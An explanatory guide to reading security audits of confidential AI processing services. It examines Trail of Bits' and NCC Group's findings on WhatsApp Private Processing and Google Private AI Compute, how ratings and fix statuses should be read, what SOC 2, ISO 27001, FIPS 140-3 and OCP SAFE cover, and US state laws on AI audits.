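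The attack works even if no genuine WhatsApp enclave is running. A fresh random number would not prevent it, because the malicious firmware can put any number into a new report. The app can detect the deception from the certificate, which AMD issued for the old version and the engineer cannot alter. It now compares the version numbers in the report with those in the certificate. NCC Group found the same fault (C6J) and also recorded it as fixed.

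The check is useful only if Meta raises the minimum version when AMD announces a new flaw. If Meta does so, the check also works against the forged microcode updates. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that the forgeries affected updates that a running processor loads, but the attestation key depends on updates loaded before the main processor starts. An attacker therefore cannot use a forged update to get a patched chip's key.

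Rotating keys can also endanger privacy. When a company replaces a public key, it usually accepts the old one for a while so that slower devices keep working. Meta could withhold the new token key from Alice's app and then recognise her as one of the few people still using the old one. For this reason, Hess and colleagues advised against frequent rotation through a public log of keys and suggested, among other options, changing the key with each app release. Any token expiry times should fall on the hour or at midnight, so that many users share them.

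### Revocation

A company that discovers a stolen key has to get everyone to reject it. This is difficult with AMD's attestation keys because their certificates last seven years, and Bakos Lang and colleagues found that AMD's revocation lists can cancel an intermediate certificate but not an individual chip's certificate.

According to Hess and colleagues, attestation keys from compromised AMD chips are freely available online, and AMD still issues certificates for those chips. WhatsApp's app accepted a report from any AMD chip, regardless of its location (TOB-WAPI-10), so a Meta insider could have downloaded a stolen key and used it to sign reports for an ordinary computer. The checks on freshness and firmware might not have prevented this, because the key can sign a fresh report, and a thief who has extracted a chip's permanent secret should be able to derive its key for any firmware version.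 An outsider would have had more trouble, because the phone also encrypts its requests to Meta's gateway.

Meta has only partly resolved this finding. It now records each server's hardware identity at registration and looks for unexpected changes later. It also publishes a digest of each approved chip's certificate in an external log, where researchers can look for chips with publicly known stolen keys. But neither measure shows that a chip was trustworthy when Meta registered it. Hess and colleagues recommended records of who had handled each chip since its manufacture, and a check in the app that the chip is on an approved list. Meta considers its current measures sufficient and plans a stronger cryptographic check for future systems.

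Revoking a certificate can lock out legitimate users. Phones use certificates from their manufacturers to prove to Private AI Compute that they are genuine. If an attacker steals a manufacturer's signing certificate, Google may have to revoke it and reject every legitimate phone that depends on it (finding HQC). An auditor should ask how many devices share a certificate and how the company would restore their access.

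### Destruction

Deleting a key should make the data it protected unreadable, even to someone who kept an encrypted copy. For connections, this property is called forward secrecy. The two sides agree on a temporary key for each session and then discard it, so a thief who later steals a long-term key can't decrypt recorded traffic. AMD's processors similarly generate new memory encryption keys each time a virtual machine starts.

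WhatsApp's connections to its enclaves had forward secrecy during the audit, but the settings also permitted methods without it (TOB-WAPI-11). A later version of the app or server could have switched to one of these without causing an error. Meta now requires TLS 1.3, the current version of the standard protocol for encrypted connections. In normal use, all its methods provide forward secrecy.

A large quantum computer could undo this protection by working out the discarded keys from the recorded set-up messages. An attacker could therefore store a user's encrypted traffic now and read it years later (TOB-WAPI-12). No existing quantum computer can do this, and the auditors rated the finding informational. They recommended quantum-resistant key exchange, which Apple and Signal already use for messaging.

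Meta has left the finding unresolved but says it is working on the change. It also considers the attack unlikely because the service hides users' identities. Hiding identities is a weak defence against someone who records traffic at the user's internet provider, since that person already knows whose messages they are storing.

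## How are findings reported, and how should a report be read?

The public report on an audit describes what the auditors found and, usually, how the company responded. Auditors write it for the company's engineers, who need enough detail to fix each flaw, and for outsiders, who want to know how far they can trust the system. Trail of Bits' report on WhatsApp Private Processing is 118 pages long and NCC Group's is 76, so many outsiders will probably read only the summaries. That is risky because a summary can omit important conditions and sometimes contains mistakes.

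### The parts of a report

The two firms arrange their reports differently but include much the same parts.

| Part | What it contains | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | Dates, main conclusions and general advice | To get an overview, before checking it against the rest |
| Scope | The auditors' questions, the software they examined and often a threat model | To see what the conclusions can cover |
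| Coverage limitations | What the auditors left out or examined only lightly | To see where a lack of findings means little |
| Findings table | The title, rating and status of every finding | To check the summary's claims |
| Finding details | How each flaw works and what the auditors recommend | To judge the evidence |
| Fix review | What the auditors saw when they checked the repairs, and when | To learn whether a flaw remains |
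| Company responses | The company's plans, or its reasons for leaving a flaw alone | To hear the company's case, which the auditors may not have tested |

A report's limitations are easy to skip, but they affect how to read the rest of it. For example, Hess and colleagues did not fully analyse the open-source software that runs Meta's Llama models. A report may list few flaws in such a component because nobody examined it closely.

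Trail of Bits describes each flaw, gives a short scenario showing how someone could exploit it, and makes separate recommendations for the short and long term. The scenario shows what an attacker must already control, which helps readers decide whether the flaw matters to them. For the gateway key that Meta could have used to identify a user (TOB-WAPI-3), the auditors suggested building the key into the app in the short term and having Fastly distribute it in the long term. Meta went straight to the long-term fix. NCC Group has no separate section for exploit scenarios, but it dates every retest.

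Some problems never become numbered findings, so anyone who relies on the findings tables will miss them. Hess and colleagues put their remarks on code quality in an appendix, outside the count of 28, with no ratings or fix statuses. One remark is that when a setting meant to switch off the language model was applied, a function in the orchestrator returned an error message but still passed the user's request to the model. Another is that the production versions of the app were connecting to Fastly's development servers. Anderson and colleagues mention only in their notes that a function in Google's connection library reports success when it has no attestation to check.

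### Two rating systems

Trail of Bits rates each finding's severity (how much harm an attack could do) separately from its difficulty (how hard the attack would be). NCC Group rates impact and exploitability, which are similar, but then combines them with other factors, such as the number of users exposed, into one overall risk. Only the overall risk appears in its findings table. Bakos Lang and colleagues define the levels roughly as follows:

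| Overall risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Critical | An immediate and easy route to total compromise |
| High | An immediate threat of compromise, or an easy route to a large breach |
| Medium | A large breach that is hard to achieve, or an easy compromise of a small part |
| Low | A relatively minor threat |
| Informational | No immediate threat |

NCC Group doesn't base a finding's overall risk rating on impact and exploitability alone. Six of its WhatsApp findings have high impact and low exploitability, but it rated one medium and the other five low. Bakos Lang and colleagues present the ratings as a suggested order for repairs and caution that they are more relative than absolute.

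A single score is convenient for engineers deciding what to fix first, but separate ratings are more useful to a reader worried about a particular attacker. A well-funded insider with plenty of time may manage an attack that would defeat almost anyone else, so a reader worried about such an insider should give the difficulty rating less weight.

### The same flaw, rated twice

Both firms reported several of the same flaws in WhatsApp's service. In the table, low exploitability means much the same as high difficulty.

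| Flaw | Trail of Bits: severity / difficulty | NCC Group: overall risk (impact / exploitability) |
|---|---|---|
| The app didn't check the firmware version in AMD's certificate | High / high (TOB-WAPI-8) | Low (high / low) (C6J) |
| The app accepted an attestation from any AMD chip | High / medium (TOB-WAPI-10) | Low (high / low) (BAR) |
| The app accepted approvals of old software, however old | Informational / not applicable (TOB-WAPI-21) | Medium (high / low) (THQ) |
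| The app fetched the gateway's key from Meta | Medium / medium (TOB-WAPI-3) | Medium (medium / medium) (PRD) |

The firms largely agree about the firmware check, although they gave it opposite labels. Both thought an attack would be hard but would do serious harm if it worked. Trail of Bits' severity rating reflects only the harm, while NCC Group's overall risk rating also accounts for the difficulty. NCC Group could reasonably have rated this flaw higher, though, because its own definition of medium risk includes a large breach that is hard to achieve.

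The two teams disagree more about the severity of a flaw involving old software. Cloudflare signs approvals that tell the app which measurements to accept, but at the time of the audits the app ignored the date on them. If someone discovered a security hole in an old version of the enclave's software, a Meta insider could therefore have kept running that version to read messages. Bakos Lang and colleagues counted this among their three most notable findings and pointed out that a corrected app can take up to three months to reach users' phones. Hess and colleagues described the same attack but rated it informational, perhaps because the flaw is harmless until someone finds a hole in an old version.

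Ratings also depend on what the auditors realise an attacker could do, so a low rating may mean only that nobody has yet found the worst use of a flaw. Both firms noticed that the host could change an enclave's environment variables without changing its measurement. Bakos Lang and colleagues mainly considered the variables holding internet addresses and port numbers, and rated the risk low (DKA). Hess and colleagues worked out that an insider could use such a variable to load malicious code, and rated the severity high (TOB-WAPI-13). One fix addressed both findings.

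### Counting the findings

| Rating | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed | Risk accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trail of Bits** | **16** | **4** | **8** | – | **28** |
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | – | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | – | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | – | 12 |
| **NCC Group** | **16** | – | **1** | **4** | **21** |
| Medium | 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Low | 10 | – | 1 | 3 | 14 |
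| Informational | 3 | – | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Meta fixed 57% of Trail of Bits' findings and 76% of NCC Group's, but these percentages are not comparable because NCC Group has no category for partial fixes and the firms did not report the same set of flaws. The breakdown by severity rating is more informative. Meta at least partly fixed every finding that Trail of Bits rated high or medium, and most of the findings it left entirely unfixed were rated informational. Of the two high-severity findings it only partly fixed, one concerns attestations from any AMD chip and the other is that outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's software from source.

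NCC Group rated no WhatsApp finding high or critical, while Trail of Bits rated eight high. Comparing only these ratings could mislead a reader into thinking that Trail of Bits had found a dangerous system and NCC Group a fairly safe one. Trail of Bits' web page for the audit could also mislead a hurried reader, because Hess and colleagues list all 28 findings with their severities but not their fix statuses.

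Anderson and colleagues at NCC Group made 11 findings in their audit of Google's Private AI Compute, and rated three medium, four low and four informational. Their findings table lists all 11 as "Reported", which means only that they told Google. Google says it is working on the findings, but the auditors do not record retesting any.

### What "fixed" can mean

An auditor may mark a finding as fixed even if the fix differs from what they recommended. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested making approvals expire quickly so that the app would stop accepting old software, and mentioned that about a week was common for similar certificates. When they retested on 10 April 2025, Meta had set the limit at 90 days, and they marked the finding fixed. Hess and colleagues had suggested a limit of 24 hours. They reviewed fixes between 23 and 25 April, reported a limit of three weeks for the enclave's software,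 and also recorded the flaw as resolved. Meta may have shortened the limit between the two checks. Under either limit, an insider could still run a version with a known vulnerability for weeks.

Auditors can also disagree about whether a fix is complete. The app and the orchestrator did not check which type of enclave an approval was for, so Meta could have sent a request to the wrong type. After Meta's repair, Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that the new check stops this attack as long as the lists of approved names for different types do not overlap, and at the time they did not. Hess and colleagues marked their version of the finding resolved because Meta had fixed the worst part, which was that software recorded only in unmonitored test logs was accepted. But they warned that an enclave could still connect to a trusted enclave of the wrong type.

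The GPU check (TOB-WAPI-28) also counts as resolved, though Meta had not yet added a way to learn when Nvidia withdraws its approval of a firmware version. For any serious finding, it is worth reading the fix review itself and noting its date.

### When a company accepts a risk

NCC Group marks a finding "Risk Accepted" when the audited company acknowledges the flaw but decides not to fix it. One example is finding D7D, which concerns the key an enclave uses for its connections.

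1. A program inside the enclave creates a connection key and a certificate for it. The enclave replaces both every five minutes.
2. The program writes the private key and the certificate to a file without encrypting the key.
3. An attacker who breaks into the enclave can copy the file and pose as the enclave.

Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the impact high, the exploitability low and the overall risk low. They recommended protecting the key with a virtual trusted platform module isolated from both the host and the rest of the enclave. When they returned on 10 April 2025, Meta had not done this, arguing that the enclave's storage is encrypted and the key is short-lived. In its formal reply, Meta added that the key exists only in memory, that Meta has since tied the certificates to random numbers from users' phones, and that it may isolate the key in the long term.

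The argument about encryption is irrelevant because encryption keeps the host out, while an attacker already inside the enclave sees the file decrypted. The short lifetime is a better defence, though at the time of the audit it was weaker than it sounds. The enclave replaced its key every five minutes, but each certificate remained valid for a year, so a stolen key could have been useful for that long (YF2). Meta reduced the validity period to ten minutes.

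With that change, accepting the risk seems reasonable. An attacker who steals a key and leaves has little time to use it. One who stays inside the enclave can steal each new key, but can probably read users' messages directly anyway. The decision depends on the other repair, because the unencrypted key would become more dangerous if Meta made the certificates last longer again.

The label describes Meta's decision, not the state of the software. In the retest notes, Bakos Lang and colleagues describe all four accepted findings as "Not Fixed". The other three are missing compiler protections in the model software, visible message lengths, and a file system that lets an attacker inside the enclave temporarily alter any program. Meta alone decided to accept the risk, although users bear part of it.

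NCC Group used the status "Not Fixed" only for the finding about attestations from any AMD chip (BAR), because Meta planned to fix it by having the app check that a chip belonged to Meta. The auditors said this check would fully address the finding. In its later reply, Meta says that publishing its machines' identities in an external log is sufficient, and doesn't mention a check in the app. That sounds closer to an accepted risk than a planned fix. Trail of Bits doesn't separate the two, and uses "Unresolved" both for flaws that Meta plans to fix and for flaws that Meta considers too minor.

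### Where the parts disagree

Hess and colleagues say in their summary that Meta has resolved three findings (TOB-WAPI-19, 20 and 21) that would have made it harder for researchers to examine the enclaves' software. But the findings table lists TOB-WAPI-19 as unresolved.

The finding concerns private files such as models and prompts, which only reviewers under confidentiality agreements may inspect. Meta publishes a digest of each folder, so that nobody can swap the files after the review. To compute it, Meta sorted the files by name, took a digest of each one's contents, and then took a digest of the results. For a folder with two files, f₁ and f₂, the published value was

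D = H(H(f₁), H(f₂))

The names affect the order but are not part of the digest. An engineer could therefore rename the files, keeping their contents in the same order, without changing D. Hess and colleagues give an example with two prompts:

| Contents | Name in the original folder | Name in the altered folder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for long chats | summarize_long_conversations.json | ignored.json |
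| Prompt for short chats | summarize_short_conversations.json | summarize_long_conversations.json |

The folders have the same digest, but in the altered one the enclave uses the wrong prompt for long chats. A malicious engineer could include a harmful file under a name that the enclave ignores, wait for the reviewers to pass over it, and then rename it so the enclave loads it. The auditors recommended packing each folder into a single archive, which preserves the file names, and publishing the archive's digest.

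The fix review in Appendix F lists TOB-WAPI-19 as "Unresolved", so the summary is wrong. The totals confirm this, because they reach eight unresolved findings only if this one is counted. The appendix also includes Meta's reply that private files cannot run unmeasured code, that code review and access controls make the attack less feasible, and that it is considering longer-term measures. The reply deals with the most dangerous version of the attack, which relied on a model in the pickle format. But it doesn't address the missing names, so an engineer might still be able to make the enclave load the wrong prompt or model.

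NCC Group's report on Google has similar inconsistencies. In the summary, Anderson and colleagues rate the risk of denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable, as low. But the findings table lists two such attacks on Google's connection library as medium risk (73W and K6T). They also claim "full coverage" of several components, including the rules for which other services Google's servers may contact. A few pages later, they call their check of those rules, which covered more than 370 services, a "light-touch review" done with little background information. Some of the links they needed led to no results.

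A summary can also state a weaker condition than the body of the report. Bakos Lang and colleagues write in their summary that hardware attacks are infeasible as long as the public logs include the identities of Meta's devices. In the body, they assume that something verifies these identities to ensure that only Meta's devices are in use. Meta's external log could satisfy the summary's condition, but it does not by itself provide the verification, which was still missing when NCC Group retested.

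A detailed report can be more reassuring than a shorter account. Trail of Bits' article about the WhatsApp audit mentions a check for dangerous environment variables such as LD_PRELOAD, which suggests unlisted ones might get through. According to the fix review, however, the enclave accepts only a fixed set of variables, and NCC Group found the same in its retest. When two accounts conflict, the one that describes what the auditors checked is usually more reliable.

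### A finding beside the company's reply

Google's Private AI Compute hides users' internet addresses with a relay and disguised tokens, much as WhatsApp does. Before each request, the phone gets a token from one of Google's servers and shows it to the relay, which Cloudflare or Fastly runs. The token doesn't tell Google whose request it is, but Google can still compare times, as Anderson and colleagues explain in finding D9U. Suppose an insider wants to find out what Alice asked:

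1. One server records that Alice's phone obtained a token at 3:00 a.m.
2. An AI server receives a request a moment later.
3. If no other phone obtained a token around that time, the request must be Alice's.

If 1,000 phones had obtained tokens in the same short period, an insider who knew only the time would have a one in 1,000 chance of picking the right phone. But connecting takes four steps, and the timing of each can rule out some candidates. An insider could also recognise someone by unusual habits, such as regularly uploading large documents or always sending two requests together.

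Anderson and colleagues rated the overall risk medium and the exploitability low. They call timing attacks the most prominent threat to users' privacy in this system, because one insider could in principle carry them out with little chance of detection. They also say the attacks are technically difficult and reveal only weak connections between users and requests.

In its reply, Google acknowledges a "theoretical risk" but argues that the system resists the attack because so many people use it at once. The auditors accept this argument and add that Google is developing a further protection. But neither Google nor the auditors say how many phones typically connect in the same period, so outsiders cannot judge how well the number of users protects each one. Google's reply also does not discuss people who have unusual habits or use the service at quiet times, whom a large crowd protects less.

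The order of the report may also influence readers. Google's reply is on page 4, in a section headed "Additional Context from Google", and the auditors' explanation of the attack is on page 18, so someone who reads from the beginning will see the company's defence well before the full criticism.

Hess and colleagues found a related weakness in WhatsApp's service (TOB-WAPI-4). Meta connects users through roughly 100 regional sites. An engineer could send all the requests from one region to a single data centre, then compare when phones fetched tokens with when they used them. The engineer could also check a guess by messaging the target to prompt a request. Meta replied that the attack would become difficult once enough people used the service, and that it would change how the app fetches tokens. Trail of Bits rated this finding informational, while NCC Group rated the similar problem in Google's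 system medium.

### What stays private

NCC Group gave Google private reports on the components it examined and then wrote a public summary of them. The summary gives the title and rating of every finding, but often little else. For example, one finding is called "Fragile and Possibly Insecure Verification of Android Client Attested Keys" (UHL). Readers learn that there were weaknesses in how Google checks phones' certificates, but not what the weaknesses were or how an attacker might use them. Withholding such details makes sense while a company is still repairing a flaw, but it means outsiders have to take the rating on trust.

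A public summary may also include claims the company added after the audit. NCC Group advised Google to show that a program's error messages never reveal users' data. Google later responded that its systems already remove such data from logs, and described how. Anderson and colleagues print this explanation and attribute it to Google, but do not say they tested it.

The WhatsApp reports are much fuller. Bakos Lang and colleagues removed some file paths from the code they quote, which makes little difference to most readers. It matters more that Hess and colleagues identify many of Meta's repairs by internal reference numbers, such as D74603096 for the check that rejects replayed attestations. Outsiders cannot look up these numbers, so they depend on the auditors' description of each change. Trail of Bits also warns that copies of its reports on other websites may have been altered, and names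 its own publications page as the only authoritative source.

Publication can take a long time. Trail of Bits did its main review of WhatsApp's service in February 2025 and dated the final report 26 August 2025, but the report seems to have become public only in April 2026. Part of the delay gave Meta time to fix flaws, but Trail of Bits confirmed the last fixes on 12 August, so they do not explain the months after August. Hess and colleagues refer to flaws that Meta fixed "before launch", so people were probably using the service for some time before they could read the audit.

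The date on a report's cover can make its results look more recent than they are. NCC Group's WhatsApp report is dated 26 August 2025, but its retests took place between 10 and 22 April 2025, so its fix statuses were about a year old by April 2026.

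## What do certifications and audit laws cover?

AI companies often answer customers' questions about security with an accountant's report or a certificate instead of a technical audit like the ones on WhatsApp's and Google's services. These documents follow published standards, which makes companies easier to compare. They vary a lot in how closely they cover isolation boundaries and keys, often depending on what the company chose to include.

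### SOC 2: an accountant's opinion on controls

SOC 2 is a report that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created for companies that handle other organisations' data. The company describes its system and lists its controls, meaning the procedures and settings it relies on. An independent accountant then examines the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Reports normally cover security, and the company decides whether to add any of the other four.

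In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed on a single date. The opinion doesn't cover whether engineers followed the controls after that date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months.

Accountants usually test a sample. Suppose engineers changed the access rules for keys 400 times in a year and skipped the required approval eight times. An accountant who checks 25 of those changes at random has about a 59% chance of missing all eight. Sampling works well for finding controls that fail often, but a single bad access rule can expose a key.

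The opinion is "clean", or unqualified, if the accountant concludes that the controls met the criteria. The accountant gives a qualified opinion if there is a significant problem and an adverse opinion if the problems are widespread. An exception is a test in which a control did not work as described. The accountant can report exceptions and still give a clean opinion, for example because another control made up for the failure. Readers therefore need to check the test results as well as the opinion.

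Among the criteria's notes on access control, one covers protecting cryptographic keys when a company generates, stores, uses and destroys them, and another covers dividing networks into separate parts. These notes are guidance, and the accountant does not have to assess each one. The criteria set no specific test for enclaves or remote attestation, but a company that wants the accountant to test its attestation checks can list them as a control.

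Many AI companies rent servers and a key management service (KMS) from a cloud provider. The company can include the provider's controls in its own SOC 2 report or carve them out. If it carves them out, the accountant does not test them, and the reader also needs the provider's SOC 2 report. That report usually lists things the provider expects its customers to do, such as writing sensible access rules. A reader with only one of the two reports may wrongly assume that it covers both companies' controls.

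Companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers and prospective customers, under confidentiality agreements. A SOC 3 report is a public version, but it leaves out the detailed tests and their results.

### ISO/IEC 27001: a certificate for a management system

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them, check that they work and correct any problems. An independent certification body, not ISO, issues the certificate. It first reviews the company's documents and then assesses how the company works in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance visit each year.

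The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in an annex. One requires rules for using cryptography, including key management. Others cover separating networks, keeping development and test systems apart from production, and managing configurations. Each control is only a sentence or two long, and a company can leave one out if it explains why in its Statement of Applicability.

The certificate is therefore evidence that a company manages security in an organised way, but weak evidence about any particular isolation boundary, because the assessor does not have to attack an enclave or read a sandbox's source code. A company could also judge a weakness an acceptable risk, record the decision properly and keep its certificate. Customers should check the certificate's scope, since a company can certify one service or office and leave its AI systems out.

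### FIPS 140-3: testing a cryptographic module

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that carry out encryption and hold keys. A manufacturer sends its module to an accredited laboratory, which tests it and submits the results to a programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. If the module passes, the programme publishes a certificate.

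The tests cover 11 areas, including how the module generates, stores and erases keys, how it identifies the people and programs that use it, and how it checks itself for faults. The standard has four levels:

| Level | Main physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | Strong enclosures, and circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover |
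| 4 | Detection of tampering from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

A certificate applies to specific versions of a module, running in an approved mode. A company that updates the firmware of its hardware security module (HSM) may be running a version the laboratory never tested. Certificates also expire. In September 2026 the programme moved the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list, so a company that still advertises one is citing a validation that is no longer active.

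The main limitation is that the tests cover only the module. A validated HSM can protect a master key perfectly and still use it for any caller the company has authorised. If the HSM helps release a data encryption key (DEK) to a virtual machine, the certificate does not cover the machine's memory. NIST cautions that conforming to the standard does not guarantee a secure module and leaves the operator to decide whether the protection is sufficient.

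### OCP SAFE: reviewing device firmware

The Open Compute Project is an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware. It launched its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or SAFE, in 2023 with support from Microsoft and Google. Large buyers had been asking manufacturers for separate reviews of the same firmware, the software built into devices such as processors, GPUs, network cards and storage drives. Under SAFE, a manufacturer hires one approved review firm and shares the result with all its customers. NCC Group was one of the first approved firms.

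Reviewers work from the source code and give the manufacturer a detailed private report. They also sign a short public report that lists issues with their severity scores and includes a digest of the firmware they examined. A buyer can compare that digest with the firmware on its own devices. SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates don't offer anything this precise.

SAFE is the closest of the four to a commissioned audit, and it matters for isolation because hostile firmware in a GPU or network card could undermine an enclave. But it does not cover how an AI company uses the device. For example, Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's enclaves did not verify the GPU's attestation (TOB-WAPI-28). A review of Nvidia's firmware would not have revealed this, because the check was missing from Meta's software.

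### A clean report and a key for the wrong workload

Suppose an AI provider stores a customer's private model weights and encrypts them with a DEK, called D. The provider has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report and a validated HSM. Its design says that the KMS should follow this rule, in which m is the measurement of the approved enclave:

Release D if account = production and measurement = m

When an engineer sets up servers in a new region, they leave out the second condition:

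Release D if account = production

A colleague approves the change and the service works normally. But any virtual machine in the production account can now obtain D, including one that an administrator starts in order to copy the weights.

| Document | What it establishes | Would it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The listed controls worked in the accountant's tests | Only if one of those controls covers attestation and the accountant tests this rule |
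| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The provider manages security to the standard | No |
| FIPS 140-3 certificate | The tested version of the HSM meets the standard | No |
| OCP SAFE report | Reviewers examined a particular version of a device's firmware | No |
| Commissioned audit | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Yes, if the auditors read the rule or request D from an unapproved machine |

The SOC 2 report is the hardest to judge. If the control is "An authorised employee approves every change to key access", the faulty change passes because someone approved it. If the control is "The KMS releases model keys only to enclaves with an approved measurement", the accountant has a reason to look at the rule, but might inspect the old region's rule and miss the new one. The report might also carve out the KMS as a cloud supplier's service, while the supplier's report leaves access rules to its customers.

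A customer can narrow the gap by asking the provider for evidence of a negative test, in which an unapproved machine in the production account requests the key in every region and the KMS refuses. NCC Group found a similar danger in its threat model for Google's Confidential Space.

### Which laws are in force?

Legislators have recently begun to require more of the largest AI developers, but as of December 2026, none of the US state laws below has an outside audit requirement in effect yet. In the table, a compliance audit checks whether a company has followed a law.

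| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | The voluntary code of practice includes outside security reviews |
| California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required |
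| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 | Annual compliance audit |
| California SB 813 | Signed; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Optional |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Regulates auditors without requiring audits |

### Illinois: an audit of the company's own promises

Illinois has the strongest of these audit duties. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law that creates it, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year.

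The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The developer must follow its framework and hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied.

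The operative text does not mention enclaves, sandboxes or encryption keys. An auditor will therefore reach these controls mainly through what the developer has promised. Compare two sentences that a framework might contain:

- "We protect model weights with strong encryption and strict access controls."
- "We release the key for model weights only to enclaves with an approved measurement."

An auditor could accept the first sentence after reading a policy and a few access lists, but would need evidence about the actual key-release rule to verify the second. The developer in the example above would be violating the second. Developers have a reason to prefer the vaguer sentence, because failing to follow their own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law still helps a determined auditor, because the report must include a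 detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls.

The framework also concerns catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly defines as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A flaw that let staff read private messages would not normally qualify. The language model in WhatsApp's summary service at the time of the audits would have been too small to count as a frontier model anyway. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so for the version with 8 billion parameters this gives

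6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

That is roughly 140 times below the threshold. The Illinois law would not have required either of the WhatsApp audits.

The law also leaves unclear whether a model's weights are still "unreleased" if the company keeps them secret but lets the public use the model. Treating them as unreleased makes the most sense, since a thief could still take them.

The law sets stricter independence rules than an ordinary commercial contract. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier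 model safety. The law does not specifically require expertise in cryptography or isolation, so a firm could be qualified to judge a developer's risk assessments but poorly equipped to test its key handling.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove details to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, as long as it explains the kind of redaction and the reason where possible. Isolation and key handling are among the details it is most likely to redact. Readers will still learn whether the auditor thinks the developer "substantially complied", what method the auditor used and who took part.

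Illinois can let developers comply with a future federal law instead of its own if, among other conditions, the federal law requires equivalent outside audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting. That condition does not mention the security of model weights, so audits under the federal law might cover key handling even less often.

### New York: detailed promises without an auditor

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer's framework to cover almost the same subjects as Illinois does, including the protection of unreleased weights. Its wording is slightly stricter because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas in Illinois it must describe how it "approaches" them. But New York does not require an outside party to check these descriptions.

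The bill that became New York's RAISE Act originally required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify their compliance, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators dropped this requirement from the final law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also omits it, even though the state's AI policy working group had recommended outside audits.

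Regulators could still add technical requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended law gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. Its rules require the largest financial companies to have independent audits of their security programmes, though internal auditors may do them. It is unknown whether the department will require the same of AI developers.

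Both states also have a narrow rule on reporting thefts. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen because its key handling failed might not have to report the theft under that rule.

### California: rules for the auditors

California's two new laws regulate the people who perform audits. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) reproduces the enacted text of one, which requires anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" from 2029 to register with the state first. A covered audit examines internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer protects its weights as promised could qualify. A voluntary security audit of a message-summarising service probably would not, unless state law required the controls under review.

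Registered auditors must follow widely recognised standards, where suitable ones exist, and may not assess systems they designed or operated themselves. Their reports must describe the scope, results and limitations, including anything in scope that they did not assess and any serious gaps in their access. These disclosures would address a weakness in some commissioned audits, such as the overstated coverage in NCC Group's summary for Google. However, the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, and it does not require the company to publish it.

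Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's own standards, if their reports cover the required subjects. Accounting firms that already produce SOC 2 reports will therefore find it fairly easy to enter this market. The law also requires each team to have enough expertise for the job, but it exempts accountants who meet their professional standards, which include competence.

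SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly says that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

Earlier drafts of the law were more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one that would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its system. A California Assembly analysis describes another, in which a state commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems. The final law requires the state to set criteria for choosing the assessors, so it contains no test that an isolation boundary must pass. Dropping the presumption was probably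 wise, because a developer could have used it to help defend a key-handling failure even if the audit had not covered key handling.

### The EU code of practice

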